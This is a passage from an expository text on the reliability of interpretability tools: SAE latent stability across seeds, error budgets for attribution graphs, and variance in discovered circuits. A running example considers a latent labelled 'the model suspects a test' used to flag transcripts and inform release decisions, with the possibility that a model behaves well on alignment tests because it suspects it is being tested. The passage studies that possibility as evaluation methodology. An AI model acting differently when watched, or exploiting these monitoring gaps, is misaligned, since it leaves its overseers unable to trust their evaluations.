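Unstable latents contribute so little to reconstruction that a good reconstruction score provides almost no information about them. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 5 million to 50 million tokens and compared them with an SAE trained on 500 million. Even the smallest training set gave nearly the same reconstruction quality, and several other scores were also close. But under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, only 2% of the latents matched the 500-million-token dictionary after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million.

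Ghosh and colleagues use a single reference dictionary for their comparison, and two dictionaries trained on 500 million tokens would not match perfectly either. They conclude that a small training set may be enough for someone who needs only the overall behaviour of an SAE, but that someone who makes claims about individual latents should check that those latents are reproducible.

### Remedies and what they cost

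One remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the latents that reappear across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Its labels scored slightly better than the ordinary SAE's, but it did slightly worse on two tests of whether removing selected latents has a specific effect. The further training also made some latents less reproducible.

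The main drawback is the need for extra training runs, although the researchers needed only a modest number. Pooling may also discard a rare latent the laboratory cares about. Lim and colleagues screen latents with less compute by predicting their stability from six statistics of a single SAE. Their predictor had an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone. The most predictive statistic was how close a latent's direction lies to those of its nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. To the researchers' surprise, latents in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. Training the predictor still requires data from several runs, and it did worse than chance when they applied it to a different family of models without rescaling the statistics.

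Jedryszek and Crook instead changed the training by adding weight regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. In Pythia 70M, the share of working latents that met the strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, at the setting they examined most closely, the number of working latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared latents rose much less than the share did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. The researchers suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not test this by training a small SAE without the penalty.

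They also report that steering (adding a latent's direction to the model's activations to change its output) succeeded 13.0% of the time instead of 6.3%. But they steered only with latents that had valid labels, and 115 of the 300 regularised latents they sampled did not. Counting those 115 as failures would lower the rate to 8%.

A third approach restricts where the directions can lie. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found that ordinary SAEs for vision models were unstable, with an average similarity of around 0.5 between runs for one common design. They proposed archetypal SAEs, in which each direction must be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one. These agreed much better between runs.

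Brzozowski and Chung attribute this agreement to initialization. The archetypal SAEs all started with the same directions, obtained by clustering the activations, so their dictionaries were identical before training. When they gave each run different initial directions on Pythia 160M, the average distance between archetypal dictionaries (one minus the cosine similarity of nearest neighbours) fell to about 0.35 during training, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary SAEs. Ordinary SAEs that started from the shared clusters also agreed with each other more closely than archetypal ones did, and they reconstructed the activations better.

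These experiments cover just one layer of a language model and one class of images, but they show why agreement between runs is informative only if the runs could have disagreed. Like an agreed recipe for extracting lead from clay, a shared starting point can help laboratories get comparable results, but it does not show that those particular latents fit the model better than others would.

### How many reruns are enough

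Suppose the laboratory retrains its SAE ten times and finds a match for the suspicion latent in eight of the new dictionaries. The estimated reappearance probability is 0.8, but ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty. The simplest 95% interval would extend from 0.55 to 1.05, which is impossible for a probability. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{N} + \dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}$$

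If a latent reappears in 8 of 10 training runs ($\hat{p} = 0.8$, $N = 10$), the 95% Wilson interval ($z = 1.96$) for its recurrence rate runs from about 0.49 to 0.94, so the latent might return in nearly every run or in only half of them.

Showing that a latent is highly stable takes many more runs. If its true reappearance probability were only 0.95, the chance of finding it in all $N$ reruns would be $0.95^N$. To show with 95% confidence that the probability is higher than 0.95, the laboratory needs this chance to be below 5%:

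$$0.95^{58} \approx 0.051, \qquad 0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

It therefore needs 59 reruns without a miss. If it plans to allow one miss, it needs 93.

By this standard, even the larger studies use "stable" loosely. A latent that returned in 91 of Gerasimov and colleagues' 95 comparisons would count as stable, but its Wilson interval extends down to about 0.90. Lim and colleagues required a match in each of two other runs, which a latent with a true probability of 0.7 would achieve about half the time. Such labels are good enough for comparing large groups of latents but not for certifying a single latent. If every run uses the same data in the same order, the interval reflects only the variation caused by the initial weights.

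### Which uses need a stable latent

A researcher can use a latent that doesn't reliably recur across training runs to generate hypotheses, because she then tests each hypothesis with an experiment. She may even benefit from training several dictionaries, since each one lacks interpretable latents that others contain.

When the laboratory uses the latent to select transcripts for review, it can keep one dictionary and measure the latent's errors. The result applies to that dictionary even if another seed would have produced different features. If the laboratory trains a new SAE for the next version of the model, it has to find the latent again and repeat the check. A stable subspace might be enough in this case, because a detector that uses a small group of directions together could keep flagging the same transcripts even if individual latents changed within the group. The laboratory would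 have to show this for the directions related to suspicion.

When a release decision relies on the claim that the model seldom suspected a test, that claim is about the model, so it should not depend on the dictionary's training seed. Song and colleagues argue that claims about causes or safety need a measured level of stability, but they accept that latents from a single run are useful for exploration. The laboratory could repeat the whole analysis with several dictionaries and compare the conclusions. If one dictionary flagged 2% of transcripts and another flagged 15%, the laboratory would have a problem even if the two latents had similar directions and labels.

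Editing the model is the most demanding use. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing a latent has the same effect as removing its match from another run. Li used vision models and compared the two changes in the model's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$, over 500 images:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

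A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25, meaning the two effects differed by no more than half the size of the original effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. In the worst case, only 304 of 512 pairs passed even though their encoder and decoder similarities were both above 0.7.

The same comparison at the layer where the researcher makes the edit shows why a threshold of 0.7 is too low for this use. There the error equals

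$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ measures how closely the two latents' activations follow each other across the images, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If $c = 0.7$, the error cannot fall below 0.51, even with the best possible values of $\rho$ and $r$. To reach 0.25, the product of $c$ and $\rho$ has to be at least 0.87.

Li also tried replacing a latent with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other dictionary. If the other run had merely divided the same space differently, such a combination might have reproduced the latent's effect. In each setting, 544 to 2,048 latents had no close match, and the combination reproduced the effect for at most 11 of them. These results come only from vision models, but they suggest that a shared subspace may not be enough to reproduce an edit. The error at the edited layer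 predicted the outcome much better than matching directions did, and was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

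## Error budgets for sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs

Retraining a dictionary shows how much its latents depend on the training seed, but the seed is only one source of error. Researchers build an attribution graph in several further steps, and each can add its own error. Metrologists draw up an error budget for laboratory results that depend on several steps. The budget lists every known source of error, its size, and how the errors combine.

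### How metrologists combine errors

The usual method comes from the GUM, the international guide to measurement uncertainty. It starts with a measurement model, an equation that relates the result $y$ to the quantities it depends on:

$$y = f(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

Suppose a technician dissolves 50 mg of salt in a 100 mL flask. She models the concentration as mass divided by volume, $C = m/V$, which gives 0.5 mg per mL. Such a model also lets her work out which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty, as OIML's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2020) explains.

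Next, she estimates the standard uncertainty $u_i$ of each input, expressed as a standard deviation. She can use repeated readings or other knowledge, such as a manufacturer's specification, and the GUM treats both the same way. Suppose her repeated weighings give 0.5 mg for the mass, and the flask's specification implies 0.5 mL for the volume.

Each input also has a sensitivity coefficient $c_i$, which is how much the result changes per unit change in that input. If the errors are independent, they combine by what JCGM (2023) calls the law of propagation of uncertainty:

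$$u^2 = \sum_i (c_i u_i)^2$$

The mass contributes 0.005 mg per mL and the volume 0.0025, so the combined uncertainty is 0.0056. To state a coverage interval, she multiplies this by a factor, typically between 2 and 3. With a factor of 2, her result is 0.500 ± 0.011 mg per mL, roughly a 95% interval if the errors are normally distributed.

Because the formula adds squares, the largest source of error dominates. The formula assumes that known biases have already been corrected. If two errors tend to rise and fall together, it needs an extra term for their correlation.

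### What the dictionary leaves out

The first entry in a budget for an interpretability tool is the dictionary's reconstruction error, the difference between the vector it should produce and the vector it does produce. Researchers often report this as the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|v - \hat{v}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|v - \bar{v}\|^2}$$

Here $v$ is the correct vector, $\hat{v}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{v}$ the average vector. A perfect dictionary scores 0, and one that always outputs the average vector scores 1.

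*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the cross-layer transcoders behind Anthropic's attribution graphs. The largest one for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest had 30 million latents, 235 of them active, and an error of 21.7%. If these are normalised squared errors, as such figures usually are, an error budget would use their square roots, 34% and 47%, because it combines standard deviations.

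Several results suggest that the error has structure, unlike random noise, so those averages may mislead in an error budget. In Smith and colleagues' experiment on harmful intent, replacing the activations with an SAE's reconstruction hurt the linear probe's performance more than 25 times as much on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar ones. Ameisen and colleagues give an extreme case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled words and capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled text was an error node, so they could not trace the source of the refusal, a failure that the average error on ordinary text would not have predicted.

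Some of the structure in the error is predictable. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders for FLUX.1, an image generator that turns noise into a picture over several steps. Without the current step as an input, the transcoders for the part of the model that processes the prompt had twice the error or needed several times as many active latents. A laboratory would correct for an effect like this rather than include it in the scatter.

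A low reconstruction error can also hide a distortion. In a joint replication by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen point out that training rewards transcoders for preserving information but not its geometry. Other researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show a lookup table, with separate latents for different combinations of inputs.

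### From a dictionary to a graph

To trace how a model answers one prompt, a researcher first replaces its MLPs with a transcoder. Without further changes, small errors would build up from layer to layer. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer model gave the same top prediction as the original model on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had limited these to prompts the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% for GPT-2 Small, though the two tests may not be equally hard.

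She therefore adds the missing part of each MLP's output back as a constant, called an error node. She also holds the attention patterns fixed, along with the factors the model uses to rescale its activations. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the original output on this prompt. Because she built it to do so, the match is no evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

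An error node has a known effect on later nodes but no inputs, so the graph cannot be traced back past it. Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves a gap that is harder to see. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph correctly leads from the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it does not show how the model found that word, which in simpler models involves searching for the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph leads from option B to the answer "B" but does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

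The graph also leaves out inactive latents. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that represent being unable to answer, and latents for familiar names suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed latents are part of the explanation but do not appear in the graph. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

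A graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researcher prunes it, groups similar latents and labels them. Addition is a good test of the labels because she can check a latent's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they labelled these latents from ordinary text. For example, they thought one latent represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

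Goodfire found a similar mismatch when GPT-2 completed "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In text examples, one of the most influential latents was active just before later years, which suggested that it represented "greater than". But its direct effect was to promote numbers above about 60 whatever the starting year, so it would favour 62 even if the starting year ended in 90. Goodfire suggests that measuring a latent's effect in isolation may partly explain the mismatch. In either case, an edge can have the right strength even if its description is wrong.

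### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. To calculate them, researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the table of rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

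The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged so that influential nodes count more. It therefore gives partial credit when only some of a node's input comes from error nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues report both scores for an example prompt that the model completes with "telephone", using 10 million latents of each kind:

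| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These scores appear to come from single graphs, but cross-layer transcoders also did better on average over a larger set of prompts.

Path length explains why such similar completeness scores can go with such different replacement scores. If 80% of every node's input comes from sources other than error nodes, then 80% of the influence survives one step back from the output, 64% survives two, and $0.8^n$ survives $n$. On another prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Then

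$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60, \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40,$$

which is close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37. The close match may be partly luck, since the path lengths come from a different prompt, but it suggests that the cross-layer transcoder does better mainly because its paths are shorter.

Shorter paths are an improvement only if the original model also takes few steps. On the capital-city prompt, the per-layer graph had a seven-step chain through latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer graph reduced this chain to latents in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the graph easier to read but hides how latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other. The transcoder that skipped a step in the small Boolean network still reproduced the network's outputs perfectly, so its graph would have had no error nodes and a replacement score of 1.

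Pruning lowers the scores because the removed nodes count as errors. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the results were:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues can generally remove about nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing completeness by about 20%. The error from removing nodes is the easiest to handle because the researcher knows exactly what she removed and can put it back.

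A better dictionary does not always produce a better graph. In another part of the joint replication, Shabalin, Piotrowski and colleagues added a direct linear connection to per-layer transcoders, which reduced their reconstruction error without generally improving their replacement scores. They suspect that the connection passes on errors from earlier layers. They also trained transcoders for GPT-2 further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705.

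### Comparing the graph with the original model

To find out how far an edge could be wrong, a researcher has to intervene on the original model and compare the result with the graph. A replacement score of 0.61 does not mean that the edges are accurate to within 39%.

Ameisen and colleagues removed every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the later latents changed. The Spearman correlation between predicted influence and measured effect, which compares rankings, averaged 0.72, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which effects are large. But this test does not check whether the graph correctly predicts an effect's sign or size. The researchers also kept attention patterns fixed during their interventions, so an effect that works by changing attention would not count against the graph. They note that direct edges are almost certain to pass under these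 conditions, and that the real test is whether the graph predicts the knock-on effects.

A stricter test compares whole vectors. The researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, again with attention fixed, and compared what happened in later layers. One layer on, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the predicted response is $r$ times as long as the true one and their similarity is $c$, this error is

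$$1 + r^2 - 2rc,$$

and its smallest possible value is $1 - c^2$, or 0.36 when $c$ is 0.8. The measured error is close to that limit, so most of it comes from predicting the wrong direction, and rescaling the predictions would hardly help. Its square root is 0.63, so the typical discrepancy is already nearly two-thirds the size of the effect.

The errors compound over later layers. The direction of the predicted response gradually gets less accurate, but its size can be far off, especially with larger dictionaries, even though these reconstruct activations better. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed rescaling factors cause much of the error in size.

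The many successful interventions in Anthropic's case studies are compatible with this because they were much coarser tests. The researchers usually changed a group of latents at once, chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and often had to push activations to a negative multiple of their original value. Success shows that the group affects the output in roughly the expected way, but it provides little evidence about the strength of any one edge.

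Measurements on other models give a similar picture. Mazur and colleagues divided up the input to a target latent in each of 86 graphs for FLUX.1, leaving out a part that they treat as constant:

| Source of the target's input | Text latents | Image latents |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier latents | 84.1% | 46.1% |
| Error nodes | 3.5% | 30.1% |
| The prompt or the noisy image at the current step | 5.9% | 11.9% |
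| Contributions too small to record | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| Removed by pruning | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The error nodes here include latents that the researchers lacked the compute to trace further. Among these measurements, the table is the closest published equivalent to an error budget for a graph, but it only shows where a value came from and doesn't estimate how wrong the value might be. Positive and negative contributions can also cancel within a row.

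Mazur and colleagues then removed latents from the original model and let everything else respond, including attention. The average Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.68 in graphs for image latents and 0.55 in graphs for text latents. The text graphs accounted for much more of their targets but ranked the effects less accurately. Much of the difference comes from small effects, since Pearson correlations, which depend more on large effects, were nearly equal at 0.77 and 0.74. Still, a graph with fewer error nodes does not necessarily have more accurate edges.

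The choice of model for the intervention also matters. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 4B processes images. Swapping the Mars latents with the Earth latents changed the answer as expected, but these tests were run on the replacement model, so they show that the latents control the replacement. The same test on the original model would have been much stronger evidence about Gemma.

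### A worked budget for one edge

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how much one latent raises another in the original model, on prompts of a certain kind. The graph gives the source's activation $a$ and the connection strength $w$. She also needs a correction factor $g$ for the difference between the replacement and the original, which she estimates by intervening on similar edges. Her measurement model is

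$$E = a \times w \times g.$$

For a product, the GUM formula applies directly to percentage errors. The figures here are invented to show the arithmetic. She rewords the prompts and finds an uncertainty of 10% in the typical activation. The interventions leave 25% in the correction factor, and retraining the transcoder suggests 15% in the connection strength. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is

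$$\sqrt{10^2 + 25^2 + 15^2} = \sqrt{950} \approx 31\%.$$

If the estimated effect is 2.0 with a standard uncertainty of about 0.6, a coverage factor of 2 gives an interval from about 0.8 to 3.2. An analyst can then say with some confidence that the source raises the target, but has little basis for saying that this edge is stronger than one estimated at 1.5.

She can also use the budget to decide what to improve. Halving the uncertainty in the activation would reduce the total only from 31% to 30%, but halving the uncertainty in the correction factor would reduce it to 22%. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error, and a budget like this could have helped the team see whether that error was the main problem for a particular use.

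Independence is a doubtful assumption here, because a transcoder that represents a latent poorly may get both the connection strength and the correction factor wrong. If those two errors were perfectly correlated, they would add up to 40%, and combining them with the remaining 10% would give a total of 41%. Errors also build up along a path, so three edges in a row, each with an independent uncertainty of 31%, would have a combined uncertainty of about 53%. At that size the formula is only a rough approximation, and the GUM's supplements describe a simulation method she could use instead. She would also have to include the variation from sampling prompts.

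### Errors that are not a spread

The 31% describes how far the effect could be from its estimate if the measurement model is right. In the question about the Second World War, the graph would leave out how the model recognised the correct year even if the edge from option B to the answer had an uncertainty of only 5%. Widening the interval would not account for the missing step, because that step is not another possible value for the edge. Similarly, for the shortcut in the Boolean network, the graph's edges could be exact and the second step would still be missing.

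OIML calls the uncertainty that comes from choosing a model "a necessary consideration". A laboratory with several plausible models can compare their results and add the difference to the budget. A researcher could likewise build one graph with a cross-layer transcoder and another with per-layer transcoders. In the Boolean network, this comparison would have revealed the step that the cross-layer transcoder skipped and the per-layer transcoders captured. It would not reveal a missing attention mechanism, because both kinds of graph keep attention fixed.

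She can at least measure how much attention matters. She removes the source latent from the original model twice, first with attention patterns fixed and then with them free to change. If the target falls by 2.0 the first time and 3.0 the second, the graph has missed a third of the effect. She can correct her estimate to 3.0 and include the uncertainty of the correction in the error budget. The corrected estimate supports a claim about the size of the effect but not about the steps behind it, because she still does not know which latents changed the model's attention.

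For the latent labelled "the model suspects a test", these omissions could be serious. Suppose a laboratory traces the model's good behaviour on its alignment tests and finds that the latent has almost no influence, with a narrow interval around zero. The latent could still have changed which parts of the scenario the model attended to, or suppressed a latent for misconduct that the graph omits because it was inactive. A researcher who is only choosing her next experiment can accept that risk. To support a release decision, the laboratory would have to suppress the latent in the original model, leave attention free to change, and see whether the behaviour gets worse, none of which requires a graph.

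## Sampling and method variance in discovered circuits

Researchers can also use activation patching to look for a circuit in the original model. This avoids the errors a transcoder introduces, but the result still depends on which prompts they use and how they score the components. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate and measures how much it changes when the prompts or the method change.

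### The quantity and its estimators

Their circuits consist of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. To measure the effect of an edge $e$ on one prompt $x$, a researcher patches in its value from a corrupted prompt $x'$ and records the change in the score $F$:

$$S(e, x, x') = F(x \text{ with } e \text{ taken from } x') - F(x)$$

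The target is the mean of this effect over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts and their corrupted versions:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[S(e, x, x')]$$

Like other patching effects, a discovered circuit is a method-defined measurand, meaning that the measurement procedure is part of the definition of what is measured. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the model's input, the circuit they found changed with the amount of noise.

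Exact patching measures $S$ directly but needs about two runs of the model per edge and prompt, or 65 million runs for GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much cheaper. It estimates the effects of all edges at once by multiplying the change in each edge's activation, $\Delta a$, by the gradient $g$, the rate at which the score responds to that activation. The gradient may change on the way from $x$ to $x'$, so a variant called EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients") averages it over $K$ intermediate points:

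$$\hat{S}_{\text{EAP}} = \Delta a \cdot g_0, \qquad \hat{S}_{\text{EAP-IG}} = \Delta a \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k$$

The intermediate points usually lie between the clean and corrupted inputs, but another version places them between the two sets of activations. A third version takes the gradient only at the two inputs and averages the two gradients.

The researcher then averages each edge's scores over the dataset, keeps the edges with the largest averages in absolute value, and drops any that no longer connect to the rest. This selection step can magnify small errors. If the circuit keeps the top 20 edges and the 20th and 21st have nearly equal scores, a slightly different set of prompts can replace one with the other.

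### Measuring the overlap between circuits

The Jaccard index compares two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

If two 20-edge circuits share 14 edges, each has 6 that the other lacks, so their Jaccard index is 14/26, or about 0.54. This is lower than the 70% of edges that each circuit shares with the other, because the denominator includes the unshared edges of both circuits. It is still far above chance, since two random 20-edge circuits in GPT-2 small would almost never share an edge.

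Méloux and colleagues used three standard tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". In subject-verb agreement, it must choose the right form of a verb, and in Greater-Than, it completes a range of years with a later year. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

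They used the bootstrap to estimate sampling variation without collecting new data. From a dataset of $n$ prompts, they drew $n$ at random with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They did this 100 times, found a circuit with EAP-IG each time, and averaged the Jaccard index over all pairs of circuits. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts.

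### How much the circuits changed

The average overlap was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 with new datasets and 0.799 with paraphrases. The bootstrap average covers very different cases. Circuit error in this table is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Task | Model | Mean overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 |
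| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Four of the Llama circuits disagree with the model on at least about two-thirds of prompts. A laboratory would reject them as inaccurate before asking how precise they were. The Greater-Than circuits are better evidence of instability, because they match the model on about four in five prompts but still have little overlap with each other.

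Surprisingly, new datasets gave more stable circuits than resamples of a single dataset. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. But for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuit error was 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets, so the two experiments probably differed in more than the resampling. The gap between 0.561 and 0.790 is therefore weak evidence about which kind of variation matters more.

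Changing the method had larger effects. For the instruction-trained Llama on IOI, the two-gradient estimator's circuit shared only one edge with the median circuit, the most typical of the seven that different settings produced. The two circuits had nine and six edges, 14 of them distinct, so their overlap was 1/14, or 0.071. Both disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, so both were poor circuits.

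The overlap was also low for the ordinary Llama on the same task, at 0.016, but here the cause was a difference in size. The two-gradient circuit had 448 edges and the median circuit had 7. Since 7/448 is about 0.016, the larger circuit must contain all of the smaller one. The index gives this pair almost the same score as two circuits with nearly nothing in common.

### Why circuits disagree

An edge's effect varies across prompts, even with exact patching. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean, a coefficient of variation of 0.5. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates the effect, the coefficient often exceeded 1, so the approximation adds noise to the existing variation.

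These figures describe single prompts, but a circuit depends on averages over many prompts. If the coefficient of variation is 1, the average over 100 independent prompts has a relative standard error of $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 10%. With exact effects it would be 5%. That is precise enough to identify an edge with a large effect, but not to rank edges whose effects are within a few per cent of each other. The coefficient is also large for any edge whose mean effect is close to zero, but such an edge is unlikely to be in the circuit.

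More prompts should reduce this sampling error. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of vision models, found that the overlap between repeated runs rose steadily with the number of examples.

More prompts cannot remove a systematic error in the estimator. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG weights every intermediate gradient equally, although the activation may change much more in some steps than in others. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 9 in the first of two steps and from 9 to 10 in the second, and the gradient of the score with respect to the activation is 1 in the first step and 0 in the second. The activation contributes 9 to the score, but EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 10 by the average gradient of 0.5 and gets 5. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in its step and adds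 the products, which gives 9.

Wu and colleagues tested CEAP on four models, including GPT-2 XL, using four samples of 1,000 prompts drawn from a pool of about 10,000. The circuits it found from different samples overlapped at least as much as those found by EAP-IG, so part of the instability comes from the estimator, and better methods can reduce it.

Some variation between prompts is a real property of the model. Wu and colleagues computed a separate circuit for each subject-verb prompt in GPT-2 small, and the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. A researcher who averages over both templates could estimate the average very precisely and still describe neither group well. She could instead report a circuit for each template, although Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone could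 cover every way of phrasing a task. Méloux and colleagues found high overlap under paraphrasing, but this may not contradict the earlier result because they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets.

The third possibility is that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, as in the small XOR networks. They would still do so if effects were computed exactly and prompts were unlimited. Méloux and colleagues say that instability is consistent with non-uniqueness but does not prove it, since sampling noise and estimator error can produce the same instability.

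### Whether different circuits do the same thing

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for non-unique circuits in five Pythia models. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, and the researchers varied how common the words were. They used ACDC, which removes edges one at a time if patching them barely changes the output, so their results do not depend on EAP. They ran ACDC three times for each of five sets of words.

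Circuits from repeated runs on words of the same frequency overlapped by an average of 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest, yet they performed equally well on each other's test prompts. In all but the smallest model, edges that appeared for at least three of the five word sets recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Most of the disagreement therefore concerned edges that the circuit could replace or do without. As a control, the researchers trained small networks to use two different rules, and the same tests detected that difference.

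In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disputes that circuits with different edges are interchangeable. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations of settings for IOI on GPT-2 small, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, and only 1% of pairs overlapped by more than 80%. Whether one circuit answered a prompt correctly was almost unrelated to whether another did, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.015.

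Circuit size explains only part of the low overlap. A third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000, and a pair with one of each can score at most 0.001. But when Mahale translated each circuit into a statement about which layers mainly produce the behaviour, the statements differed for 27% of same-size pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits.

Neither study's figures for agreement on individual prompts settle whether the circuits work the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that, in the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of prompts. But two unrelated circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% by chance. A low kappa between two accurate circuits shows that their few mistakes fall on different prompts, which is weak evidence that they work differently on the rest.

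The two studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept one method and required its circuits to perform well. Mahale changed the method, including how to disable the excluded edges and how to score the result, which often changed the quantity being measured too. Mahale's statements about the model depended most on the choice of score and hardly at all on the choice of prompt sample. A laboratory that bootstraps its prompts but tries only one method could therefore report a narrow range and miss the larger source of variation.

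### The proposed minimum of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They describe this as a tentative guideline that needs wider discussion. Two 20-edge circuits must share at least 18 edges to have an index above 0.8, since 18/22 is about 0.82 and 17/23 is about 0.74.

Of the eight cases in the table, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement passes, and its circuit has a single edge. A one-edge circuit is easy to reproduce if one edge has a much larger effect than the others, but it reveals little about how the model chooses a verb.

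The index also gives every edge equal weight. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found that they could remove about half the edges from a published Greater-Than circuit and a fifth from a published IOI circuit without making either less faithful to the model. Two circuits could therefore differ in all those edges but share all the important ones. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an index weighted by importance might reveal a stable core, and their own data suggest that one exists. Across 330 Greater-Than circuits found in GPT-2 small under varied settings, only 464 edges appeared, and the most common one was in 91.5% of the circuits.

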